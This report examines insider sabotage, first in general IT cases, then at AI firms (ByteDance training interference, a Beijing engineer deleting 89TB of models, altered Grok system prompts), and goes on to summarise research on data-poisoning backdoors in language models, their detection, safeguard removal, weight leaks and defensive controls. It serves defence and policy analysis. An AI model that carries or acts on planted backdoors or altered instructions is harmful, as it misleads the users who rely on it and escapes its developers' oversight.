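Maxwell Schultz, from Columbus, Ohio, worked as an IT contractor for a company with operations in Houston. After the company ended his contract in May 2021, he posed as another contractor to get a login and reset about 2,500 passwords. This locked thousands of employees and contractors across the United States out of their computers.

The attack cost the company more than $862,000, according to the Justice Department's November 2025 release, including lost staff hours, disrupted customer service and the labour of restoring the accounts. Resetting a password destroys no data, so nearly all of the loss came from the interruption.

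Schultz pleaded guilty and admitted he did it because he was upset about losing his job. His admission is better evidence of motive than exists in most of these cases, though a defendant hoping for a lighter sentence has a reason to accept the prosecutors' explanation. The court set his sentencing for 30 January 2026. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a fine of 250,000 dollars.

Schultz knew how the company worked and who else had access, so after it closed his account, he got back in by impersonating one of those people.

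### Grievances without a dismissal

Mohammed Umar Taj was still employed by a company in Huddersfield, England, when he attacked its systems. The company suspended him in July 2022, and within hours he began changing login names and passwords. The next day he also changed its multi-factor authentication settings. The disruption affected the company's staff and its clients in Germany and Bahrain.

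West Yorkshire Police said the company lost at least £200,000 of business and its reputation was damaged. Taj pleaded guilty, and in June 2025 Leeds Crown Court sentenced him to seven months and 14 days in prison. His employer had told him it no longer trusted him at work, but had left him able to change other people's logins.

Han Bing, a database administrator at the large Chinese estate agency Lianjia, was still employed there but unhappy about an internal transfer. In June 2018 he used his administrator's rights to delete the data on four servers that ran the company's financial system. Tens of thousands of employees then waited for their pay, according to the technology news site BleepingComputer, which reported the judgment in 2022.

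Han seems to have had a grievance before the transfer. He had warned colleagues and managers several times that the financial system was insecure, and he felt ignored. An ethics director at Lianjia testified that Han often argued with his supervisors. His warnings may well have been right, since one administrator could easily destroy the system.

Lianjia's investigators quickly narrowed the suspects to the five people who had enough access, and Han was the only one who refused to give them his laptop password. Restoring the data cost only about 180,000 yuan, or 30,000 dollars, but a court sentenced him to seven years in prison.

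### Comparing the six cases

| Case | Grievance | Access path | Delay after the event | Damage | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, Opexus | Firing over past convictions | Muneeb's connection left open | About 6 minutes | About 96 databases deleted; some public requests lost for good | Muneeb pleaded guilty; jury convicted Sohaib, who faces up to 21 years |
| Kandula Nagaraju, NCS | Firing for poor performance | Administrator login left working | 4 months after his last day | About 180 virtual servers deleted; S$918,000 | 2 years 8 months |
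| Davis Lu, Eaton | Reduced duties, then dismissal | Code planted while employed | Sabotage under way within about a year; logic bomb ran when his account closed | Thousands of users locked out; amount disputed | 4 years |
| Maxwell Schultz, Houston company | End of contract | Another contractor's identity | Soon after, in May 2021 | About 2,500 passwords reset; $862,000 | Pleaded guilty; maximum 10 years |
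| Mohammed Umar Taj, Huddersfield company | Suspension | Access kept during suspension | Hours | Staff and clients disrupted; £200,000 of lost business | 7 months 14 days |
| Han Bing, Lianjia | Transfer and ignored warnings | Administrator's rights in his current job | Unclear | Financial data deleted on four servers; pay delayed | 7 years |

In three of the cases (the Akhters, Nagaraju and Taj), the employer could have prevented most of the damage by closing an account on time. That would not have stopped the other three, because Lu's code was already in place, Schultz used someone else's identity, and Lianjia had no reason to close the account of an administrator it still employed.

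The punishments do not match the financial losses. Han's sentence was more than ten times as long as Taj's, although the repairs at Lianjia cost much less than Taj's employer lost in business. The two men were tried under different countries' laws, and repair bills leave out harm such as unpaid wages. The loss figures are also hard to compare because most come from employers or prosecutors, and some include staff time and lost business while others cover only repairs.

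All six cases involved deletion or a lockout, which people notice almost at once. None was mainly about quietly changing data, although alteration was the most common method in Gardner and colleagues' count. Somebody noticed these six cases and took them to court, as with the cases in Gardner and colleagues' collection, so a former engineer who changed a few figures and left everything running would probably be missing.

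## Have insiders sabotaged AI projects?

Insiders have damaged at least two AI projects, both in China in 2024. An intern at ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, interfered with a colleague's training runs and perhaps with much more, and an engineer at a Beijing technology company deleted another department's models and data. Both were still employed at the time. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI also reported unauthorised changes to a chatbot already in public use.

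The evidence is weaker than in the cases from other industries. A court convicted the Beijing engineer, but most of what is known about ByteDance comes from the opposing sides in an unfinished lawsuit, and the only explanations of what happened at xAI come from the company itself.

### The ByteDance intern

In 2021, Tian Keyu became an intern on ByteDance's commercial technology team, which developed models that generate images and video. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024 for interfering with its training runs, so the dismissal cannot have been the reason for the interference.

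The public heard about it two months later, through rumours. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) described posts on Chinese social media alleging that the incident involved 8,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, and caused up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance then confirmed the dismissal but called those figures "seriously exaggerated". It said the intern had disrupted a research project but had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

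According to 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, a Taiwanese news report, ByteDance told its staff in an internal notice of 5 November 2024 that Tian had written and altered code in June and July to attack his team's training runs. The company said he did this because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. People inside the company told reporters that he had repeatedly denied it, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. They gave his refusal to admit fault as a reason for suing him.

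ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Chinese companies often sue employees, but The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that suing an intern for so much is unusual. The damages claim was about a ninth of the rumoured loss.

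The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技. The report also says he forfeited all his wages as an intern. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals those wages plus ByteDance's legal costs, so it is unclear whether he lost the wages in addition to paying the award. He accepts the award as fair. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026.

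### What Tian admits and what his colleagues allege

Tian told Bloomberg in October 2026 that he had been wrong to shut down another intern's program, and that he had done it to free computing power for other researchers, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*. News was spreading at the time that investors had put nearly $30 million into his new AI company.

Tian went into more detail on a Chinese podcast. He said a new intern had been taking other people's share of the chips and stopping their jobs, and that complaints to the team leader had changed nothing. Tian had a GPT chatbot write a program that could freeze or stop this intern's jobs. He says he used it by hand about five times in roughly ten days (杨, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, 2026). He denied ever being short of chips himself and called his conduct a simple kind of justice, though also immature. When the interviewer asked whether he had done the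 same thing he objected to, Tian replied that the other intern had administrator rights and so had acted more openly (字母榜, *田柯宇“投毒”疑云*, 2026).

Less than 13 hours after the podcast appeared, former colleagues published a long statement contradicting Tian. 虎嗅's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), an article openly hostile to Tian, summarises their allegations. The colleagues say the interference lasted from March to July 2024, starting with LlamaGen, a small research project, and moving on to Goku, a much larger video project. They say Tian altered software that the whole training cluster used and made the damage look like random faults. According to them, Goku's runs had been failing every day or two, but eventually could not last three hours.

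According to the statement, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the cause, and some began to doubt their own technical judgement. The colleagues say that Tian joined the meetings about the failures and changed his code in response to what he heard. On 30 July someone found altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only its owner and Tian had used it. When the team leader asked Tian what he had been doing there, Tian said he wanted to study the code.

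These are allegations by colleagues whose work suffered, which gives them an interest in the dispute. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) describes their statement as one side's account and notes that Tian had not yet answered it in public. Reporters at 凤凰网科技 checked three of the signatories and found that all had been interns at ByteDance and two were joint first authors on Goku. They therefore probably saw some of the events, but this does not confirm their conclusions about who caused each failure.

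Z Finance has two objections to Tian's explanation of his motive. First, LlamaGen used fewer than a hundred GPUs and nobody was monopolising the chips at the time, so he could not have been protecting colleagues from a monopoly. Second, a training run that continues without improving the model still occupies its chips, so none are freed for anyone else. Both objections are strong if the colleagues are right about what he did, but neither applies if he only stopped one person's jobs for a few days.

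Another detail in the colleagues' account fits the company's explanation. Tian led an image project that used more than a thousand GPUs, at first about as many as Goku. In June 2024 managers began moving GPUs to Goku. Someone in Tian's position might well have resented that, although he says he did not.

Even by his own account, Tian deliberately disrupted a colleague's training runs without permission, which is sabotage on a small scale. Tian, ByteDance and his former colleagues disagree about how long it lasted, whose work it affected and whether he acted for himself or for others. All three accounts involve a dispute over computing power. Such disputes are especially likely in AI development because researchers on the same team compete for the same expensive chips.

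Tian's career suffered less than might be expected. In December 2024, less than three weeks after the court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit, a paper with Tian as first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He lost one job offer, but later told the podcast that the attention had helped his company.

### The Beijing engineer

The other Chinese case involved Wang (press reports omit the full name), who worked on software for short AI-made dramas at a technology company in Beijing's Dongcheng district. It had nothing to do with chips going to the wrong team. 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong report, gives the fullest account.

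Between 23 July and 5 August 2024, Wang's department posted three notices in its work chat telling staff to move their files from an old server cluster to a new one. The notices said the department would then lose the right to use the old cluster. Everyone, including Wang, replied "received". But the company did not close the logins, and on the afternoon of 3 September Wang logged back in with his old account.

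He looked for his own department's folder but did not find it. He then tried to list the files in a folder belonging to the department that made AI games, but the system was slow to respond. He gave up, used the highest administrator rights to enter a command to delete everything in the folder, and went home.

The command ran for more than 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed a problem, traced it to Wang's computer and stopped the command. The folder held all of the games department's development files, including several models for creating and rendering 3D images, along with their training data, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). The command affected about 89 terabytes. The department's research stopped while the company tried to recover the data, and it is unclear from the reports how much it recovered.

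The login should not have worked, but an alert within the first hour could still have saved most of the material. At a steady pace, 89 terabytes in 17 hours is about five terabytes an hour.

Wang said that he had deleted the files because he thought nobody needed them. This is not absurd, since his own department had just moved out and its folder was gone. But he had no business using the server, had not managed to list the files in the games folder, and had no grounds to assume that another department had abandoned them.

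Prosecutors found messages that pointed to a different reason, and concluded that Wang had deleted the files to make room for a model belonging to a man named Gao, who also worked in the industry. Before the deletion, Wang had agreed to secretly use his employer's computers to run models and data for Gao. More than a month afterward, he told Gao that the training had not helped much, that his next job might not offer such large resources, and that he would dare to do it again.

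The messages are good evidence that he wanted the space, but weaker evidence that he knew the games department still needed its files. He may have both wanted the space and mistakenly thought the files were unwanted, because someone looking for free storage has a reason to believe that about a large folder. Neither explanation involves a grudge against the company.

The court convicted Wang of damaging a computer information system. On 4 March 2026 it sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan in compensation. The appeal court upheld the judgment on 26 June, finding the facts clear and the evidence sufficient, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026).

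Wang's conduct only loosely fits the definition of insider sabotage. He meant to delete the files, but if the prosecutors are right, the harm to the games department was a side effect that he did not care about. The department's losses would have been the same if he had intended to harm it.

### Grok's altered instructions

The changes at xAI affected the system prompt, or written instructions, of its chatbot Grok. In February 2025 users found the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied on the social network X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, believing it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the line.

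On 14 May 2025 Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that somebody had altered the prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish the chatbot's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

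If Babuschkin's explanation is correct, the February change was a well-meant breach of procedure, not sabotage. The motive for the May change is unknown. xAI did not name the person responsible, give a reason or announce a dismissal. That person may have wanted to embarrass the company, but Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, so they may equally have agreed with him or hoped to please him.

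Both explanations also suit xAI, because a company embarrassed by its product would rather blame one employee than its own policy. No independent investigator seems to have confirmed either. The two incidents do show that a few lines of text can change what a live chatbot tells a very large number of people.

### Motive, access and timing

| Case | Motive | Access | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian, ByteDance | Disputed: unhappy with his team's share of resources, or angry at another intern | Current access as an intern | Before his dismissal: about ten days by his account, nearly five months by his colleagues' |
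| Wang, Beijing company | Storage for private work, according to prosecutors | Old login that his employer had left working | While employed, about four weeks after the last notice |
| Grok, February 2025 | Meant to help, according to xAI | Current employee's power to change the prompt | While employed |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unknown | Got round the review of prompt changes | Unknown, though xAI's remedies imply a current employee |

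Only the ByteDance case clearly began with a grievance. Wang resembles the former employees in other industries who got in through accounts that should have been closed, but he was still employed. He had lost the right to use the old cluster when his department moved to a new one, and his employer relied on notices in a work chat to keep him out.

Nobody in the table is known to have stolen a password. Tian and Wang also had access well beyond their own work. Tian could stop a colleague's jobs, and Wang could delete another department's files.

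### No documented case of a dismissed engineer

There seems to be no public record of a dismissed engineer damaging an AI developer's models out of resentment. Tian comes closest, but he acted before he lost his job. He says ByteDance withdrew his access soon after discovering him and that he could not even open its chat program, so he had little opportunity to retaliate. Other insiders have harmed AI companies in other ways. Linwei Ding, for example, copied more than 500 confidential files from Google and received a prison sentence of just under a year for stealing trade secrets, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

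The simplest explanation for the gap is that such cases are rare. The figures from the 2005 case study suggested that fewer than one dismissal in 5,000 leads to sabotage, even allowing generously for missed cases. If AI developers around the world dismissed 2,000 engineers a year, that rate would produce fewer than one case every two and a half years. The true rate is probably higher for engineers with privileged access, but large AI developers have not existed for long, so a few years without a known case would not be surprising.

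Companies may also have kept cases to themselves. ByteDance confirmed Tian's dismissal only after rumours had spread, and his colleagues waited two years to publish their account. Wang's employer went to the police in October 2024, but the case became widely known only after China's top prosecution office published it, on 4 August 2026 according to 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026). The reports still do not name the company. An employer that restored its files from a backup and settled with the engineer would have had no reason to tell anyone. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, lists Wang's case in its public monitor of AI incidents as *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects*, but the monitor relies on news articles and will miss cases the press never hears about.

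Employers may have missed some sabotage because large training runs often fail without it. 虎嗅 quotes Meta's figure of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, during the training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. If Tian's colleagues are right, specialists spent months examining deliberate damage and blaming the equipment or their own code, until one of them found the altered file by chance.

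If sabotage is rare, that could explain the gap without any hidden cases. The other two reasons apply to different kinds of damage. A company would almost certainly notice if its models were deleted, but it could keep the loss secret. It might never recognise small changes to training code or data as sabotage, especially if the engineer responsible had left and the faults had stopped.

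## How much harm could a resentful engineer do to an AI project?

An engineer who deletes a model's files mostly hurts the company that was training it, but one who plants a backdoor, removes the model's safeguards or releases its weights can also hurt people outside the dispute. The known cases of insider sabotage at AI companies involve only deletion, interference with training runs and perhaps altered chatbot instructions, so much of the comparison below is based on how the systems work and on laboratory experiments.

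| Harm | What the company loses | How soon staff would notice | Whether the company can undo it | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data or checkpoints | Computing time, and data it paid people to produce | Usually within a day | Yes, if copies survive; otherwise it must repeat the work | Few people, though customers may wait longer |
| Quietly degrading a training run | Computing time, staff time and confidence in its results | Days to months | Usually, by going back to a sound checkpoint | Users, if the company releases a faulty model |
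| Planting a backdoor | Trust in the model | Possibly never | Not with certainty, short of retraining on clean data | Anyone who relies on the model |
| Removing safeguards | Control over what the model will help people do | Hours or days in a public product, longer in an internal one | Yes for the model, but not for what people did with it | People whom a user harms with the model's help |
| Releasing or misusing weights | Secrecy and its lead over competitors | At once if someone publishes them, possibly never if someone copies them privately | No, once other people have copies | Anyone harmed through a copy the company cannot control |

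### Deletion, with and without copies

The cost of a deletion depends mainly on whether the engineer can also reach the backup copies. In an invented example, a company trains a model on 10,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour, and the run should take 60 days. The chips cost $20,000 an hour in total, or $28.8 million for the whole run. On day 50, after 1,200 hours of training, an engineer deletes every checkpoint she can reach.

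In the better case, the system saves a checkpoint every four hours and immediately copies it to storage that her accounts cannot access. The company loses at most four hours of training, worth $80,000. If staff need another 12 hours to work out what happened and restart the run, the idle chips cost another $240,000, bringing the total to as much as $320,000. Three quarters of that comes from the idle time, so a faster restart would save more than extra checkpoints.

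In the worse case, there are no copies, or she can delete those too. The company loses all 1,200 hours, worth $24 million, plus the same $240,000 for the restart. That is about 76 times as much, and the model will be at least 50 days late.

The date also matters much more without copies. On day 2, the same deletion would cost about $1.2 million instead of $24.24 million. With copies, it would cost up to $320,000 on either day.

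These sums leave out lost sales and the price of replacing deleted data. They also apply only if the company can keep the cluster for another 50 days, which may be difficult if another project has already booked it.

### A training run that goes quietly wrong

Copies give less protection against a change that nobody notices at first, because every later checkpoint contains the damage. Suppose someone alters the training code on day 20 of the same run and colleagues find the change on day 40. The company has wasted 480 hours of computing, worth $9.6 million, even if it kept every checkpoint. It also loses the first 20 days unless it has a checkpoint from before the change and knows when the change happened.

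*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a degraded model as fairly easy to detect. Standard tests would show that it performs worse than expected. If someone had tampered directly with the weights, staff could compare the model with earlier checkpoints and with the error rates recorded during training.

It is easier to notice that a model is worse than to find out why, as Tian Keyu's former colleagues at ByteDance say they discovered. Banerjee and Aarne also exclude sabotage of the training infrastructure from their analysis, although they call it quite plausible, so their reassurance doesn't cover the kind of interference those colleagues describe.

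The damage can also spread to later models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies use existing models to produce training data, write code and evaluate new systems. Sabotage of one model could therefore affect its successors, and the effects could compound in ways that are hard to detect. Delaney and colleagues also warn that an insider could undermine safety research. If a false result led a company to release a dangerous model, the release would harm the model's users as well as the company.

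### The 250-document experiment

A backdoor leaves a model working normally until a particular trigger appears, so ordinary tests can miss it. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the possible harm with an invented story set in 2028, in which foreign spies plant a backdoor in a popular coding model. The model adds security flaws to American software for nine months before anyone finds out. Companies and government agencies have to rewrite years of work because they cannot tell which code is safe. The story shows why outsiders might suffer most from a backdoor, but it is not evidence that a resentful engineer could create one like it.

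In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute) jointly published the best-known experiment on how much bad data it takes to create a backdoor. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

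Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double the usual amount of clean data. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

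The poisoned documents trained models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The backdoor did not work reliably in any model with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

The team chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure as soon as the main training ends. A backdoor that produces insecure code, for example, usually needs further training before researchers can measure it reliably. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier research found it harder to backdoor code or get round safety limits than to produce gibberish.

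Souly and colleagues also ended their main experiment before the later training in which companies teach a model to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive a realistic version of that training. In a separate test, they taught a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

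They did test one harmful behaviour on a smaller scale, using the later stage of training to give two existing models a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. This shows that a harmful backdoor is possible, but not that 250 documents would produce one in a leading commercial model. Similarly, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the gibberish result makes poisoning more plausible, but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

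A later experiment suggests that harmful behaviour can require many more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor for running an attacker's commands survived later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters. With roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, one type of trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts, and another did so on about 10%. With 2,500 documents, the second type worked on only 1.4%.

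The 250-document result matters less for insiders than for outsiders. Anthropic notes that attackers' main difficulty is getting material into the training data at all, not producing enough of it. An engineer who can edit the data doesn't face that difficulty and could add far more than 250 documents. Adding only a few would still help her avoid notice, because colleagues are less likely to come across 250 bad documents than half a million.

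Insiders have another advantage in the later stages of training. Banerjee and Aarne note that most of the data for those stages is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to change it. But few of a company's engineers work on that data, and a resentful engineer may not be one of them.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

The longest public effort to detect backdoors is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In 2020, research teams began developing tools to inspect finished models, and independent testers tried the tools on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that detection is possible but becomes harder as models grow.

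Some tools searched the weights for unusual statistical patterns. They were quick but worked best on small models, because the signs of a backdoor became too faint in large ones. Other tools were meant to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. They worked better on larger models but required much more computing. Both could raise false alarms, because a model with no backdoor can learn a misleading shortcut that looks like one, such as recognising cows partly by the grass around them.

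In one round of tests on language models, the four best tools identified every backdoored model, but only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time were included. When testers tried the same tools on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely and at worst were little better than guessing. An earlier round on question-answering models showed only a small drop in performance for weaker backdoors, so the problem may depend on the type of model, though 12 models are too few to be sure.

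Reese and colleagues say that no one has solved the problem of completely removing a backdoor. Existing methods can weaken it, but nobody can be certain it is gone, and the repair may damage the model's normal abilities. The only dependable remedy is to retrain the model on data known to be clean. In the invented example, this would cost $28.8 million, and the company would first have to work out which data was clean.

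The programme mostly covered models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it offers little direct evidence about the largest ones now in use. But its tools inspected finished models without the original training data, whereas a company investigating one of its own engineers would have that data, the code's history and login records. The company might therefore find the change that created the backdoor even if no tool could detect the backdoor in the model.

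The sources differ on whether backdoors have appeared outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Banerjee and Aarne say a security researcher planted a backdoor in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 2025. That researcher was an outsider, and neither report describes an employee planting one.

### Missing safeguards and released weights

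Developers train their models to refuse some dangerous requests and often add separate filters. If someone removed these safeguards from a public chatbot, users would probably notice within days, and the company could restore the earlier version. But it could not take back any dangerous instructions the chatbot had already given.

An engineer inside the company may not need to remove a model's safeguards. Delaney and colleagues explain that developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards, for purposes such as safety testing. If an authorised engineer misused one, there would be no outside users to notice, so detection would depend on whether the company recorded her requests and whether anyone read them.

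Once copied weights leave the company, the company permanently loses control of the model. Delaney and colleagues note that the new holders could train away the safety measures and use the model without the developer's monitoring. The company could change its passwords and sue the engineer, but could not make everyone delete their copies. Taking the weights is theft or leaking rather than sabotage, though the same grievance could lead to either.

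The harm a leaked model could do to outsiders depends on whether a similar model is already free to download. If one is, the leak gives criminals little they couldn't already get, and most of the loss falls on the company. A leak is much more serious if the model is better than any public one at finding security flaws or helping with biological weapons. Delaney and colleagues name large cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons among the worst possible results of insider misuse. They present these as risks companies should assess, not as things resentful employees have done.

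### How internal models raise the stakes

Companies usually use a new model internally before they release it, so some employees have a more powerful tool than the public does. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues argue that such models increase the damage one insider can do, both because a malicious employee can use them to do harm and because the models are themselves valuable things to steal or sabotage.

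The second claim is easier to accept. A leading model is a set of files that took a large investment to produce, and no earlier employer in this report had an asset quite like it. If the company also uses the model to build the next one, damage to it can disrupt more than one project.

How much an AI model would help a resentful engineer depends on the kind of sabotage. An engineer who wants to delete a folder needs permission to delete it, and a more capable model would help almost nothing with that. An advanced model could help more with a cyberattack or subtle sabotage, because it might supply skills the engineer lacks.

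Delaney and colleagues accept that the extra danger depends on how much more capable the internal model is than publicly available ones. They propose controlled experiments to measure the difference, but do not estimate it. A dismissed engineer also normally loses access to the internal model, so this argument applies mainly to current employees.

### Whether revenge would take these forms

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders "moderately likely" to attack the integrity of AI systems, which means secretly tampering with them. They consider foreign governments the most likely attackers. Their insider category includes people with personal grievances, foreign recruits and people acting for a cause, and they don't rate those with grievances separately. They reason that the threat of prison deters insiders, but that those who do act are more likely to succeed because of their access and knowledge.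 They worry about both executives, who can overrule security controls, and junior researchers, who work directly on models without attracting much attention.

This rating is a judgement, not a calculation from past incidents. Delaney and colleagues also list grievances among insiders' motives, but do not estimate how often grievances lead to harm. The two reports come from the same institute, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between reports from separate organisations would be.

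Resentful engineers will probably seldom choose the subtler kinds of harm, because revenge tends to be quick and visible. Deleting files has an immediate effect that the employer cannot ignore. A backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, perhaps years later, and the engineer must know enough about training to make it survive later stages and tests. Degrading a run can take weeks of continued access, which a dismissal normally ends. The six cases from other industries all involved deletion or lockouts, and most saboteurs in the 2005 study used simple methods.

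However, subtle sabotage would rarely reach the courts even if it were common, and some known saboteurs, such as Davis Lu, were patient. Engineers who resent a lost promotion or a quarrel over computing power also usually keep their access, because they still have a job.

Deletion is therefore the most likely form of sabotage by someone who has just been dismissed and can still log in. Quiet interference is more plausible from an employee who has been angry for months. A harmful backdoor seems the least likely of the three, because it takes the most skill and gives an angry person the least satisfaction.

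The argument from impatience is less reassuring for model weights. An engineer who already has access to them may be able to copy them in an evening, without the long preparation that a backdoor requires. If she then publishes them, her employer will find out at once but be unable to undo the release.

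## How can an AI company limit what any one engineer can damage?

An AI company can restrict what each account may change or delete, require a second person to approve the most dangerous actions, and keep backups that no one person can destroy. These measures work even if nobody spots an angry engineer in advance, and they also protect against honest mistakes. Most of the advice on them comes from security specialists. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI companies with and without such controls, so the case for them depends on how they work and what they would have changed in known incidents.

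### One request to delete old checkpoints

In the invented 60-day training run from the previous section, the system saves a checkpoint every four hours, so by day 50 there are 300. If each takes up 10 terabytes and storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, keeping them all costs $75,000 a month. Mara, an engineer on the project, asks to delete 200 of the older ones. Her request is sensible, but a saboteur might make a very similar one.

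Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their current work needs. Mara's everyday account can read checkpoints but cannot delete them. The service account that saves them can add files but cannot overwrite or remove any, so someone who copied its key could not wipe the storage. To set these limits, the company first has to find out what each person and program can do. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a former US Justice Department official, suggested that AI developers begin by listing their proprietary data and who has access to it. Some of the smaller companies he had advised had not thought about insiders at all.

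Mara therefore applies for temporary permission. She names the 200 files, gives a reason and is allowed to delete them for two hours, after which the permission expires automatically. The time limit means that very few people can delete checkpoints on any given day and that there are fewer permissions to cancel when someone is dismissed, although it does not stop an attack within those two hours.

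Separating teams limits Mara's permission to her own project's storage, whereas Wang, the Beijing engineer, had administrator rights over the files of a department he did not work for. In a stricter version, a storage team carries out all deletions, and Mara can only request them.

A colleague then has to check that the list leaves out the newest checkpoints and approve the request. The system deletes only the files on the list. If his approval unlocked the whole folder, Mara could get approval to delete 200 old files and then delete the 100 that matter. At Opexus, a rule like this could have prevented the loss of the databases even though Muneeb Akhter's connection was still open.

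Two-person approval works badly when the second person stops reading the requests. Someone who receives 40 routine requests a day will probably start approving them by habit. The company can reduce that number by having a program delete old checkpoints under a fixed rule, so that people only have to judge the exceptions.

After approval, the system can hide the files for two weeks before erasing them, which gives anyone who notices a mistake time to reverse it. It also records who asked, who approved and what was deleted. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, recommends that companies keep such records in a system that accepts new entries but does not allow edits. Muneeb Akhter, who allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear logs, could not have cleared logs kept on a separate system that he had no power to change.

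A log can show when damage began and which account was used, though it does not prevent the damage. It can also clear an innocent colleague. But if several engineers share one administrator account, the log cannot show which of them used it.

### Backups that nobody can erase alone

Someone may still get around the approvals, and then the company depends on its backups. The training team should not be able to delete these, so a safe backup sits in a separate account with its own administrators, who cannot delete the originals. Many storage services also offer a retention lock, which prevents anyone, including the file's owner, from deleting a file before a set date.

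Companies encrypt model weights to protect them from thieves, but anyone who destroys the only key makes every copy of the weights that depends on it useless. Deleting a key therefore needs the same delay and second approver as deleting a checkpoint.

The copies also have to go back far enough. If a harmful change goes unnoticed for more than a week, a company that has kept only the past week's checkpoints has nothing but damaged ones. In Mara's project, keeping one checkpoint from each day would require 600 terabytes by the end of the run, costing $15,000 a month, far less than the $24 million of computing at stake by day 50. Staff also need to practise restoring the copies, because a backup that nobody has loaded may be incomplete.

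Of these measures, protected backups probably give the most protection for the least trouble. They limit the harm from the worst kind of deletion to a delay of hours, and most researchers never notice the backups.

### Checking changes to code and data

Requiring a colleague to review each change to shared code can stop some sabotage. A reviewer at Eaton might well have asked why Davis Lu's code checked whether one particular employee's account was still active. Review does not cover researchers' private experimental code, but a company can configure its cluster to start a large training run only if the code matches a reviewed version.

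Computers can make that comparison with a fingerprint, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. RAND recommends a similar check for security software, in which staff keep a protected, read-only copy of the correct version and frequently compare it with the software in use. RAND notes that companies could extend the method to protect the rest of the system from tampering. Tian Keyu's former colleagues at ByteDance describe altered code that regular comparisons might have exposed much sooner, if they had covered the right files.

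Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping records that auditors can check, showing what training data a company used and where it came from. Such a record might list each file's fingerprint, source and arrival date, the person who added it and the models trained on it. If investigators later discover that one engineer added poisoned files, they can find everything else she added and every model that might be affected. The record would also help the company decide which data is clean enough for retraining.

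These records show where a file came from, but not whether it is harmless. If Mara's job is to write training examples, her poisoned examples will have an accurate record with her name on it. Being named might deter her, but the system would still accept the examples.

### RAND's five security levels

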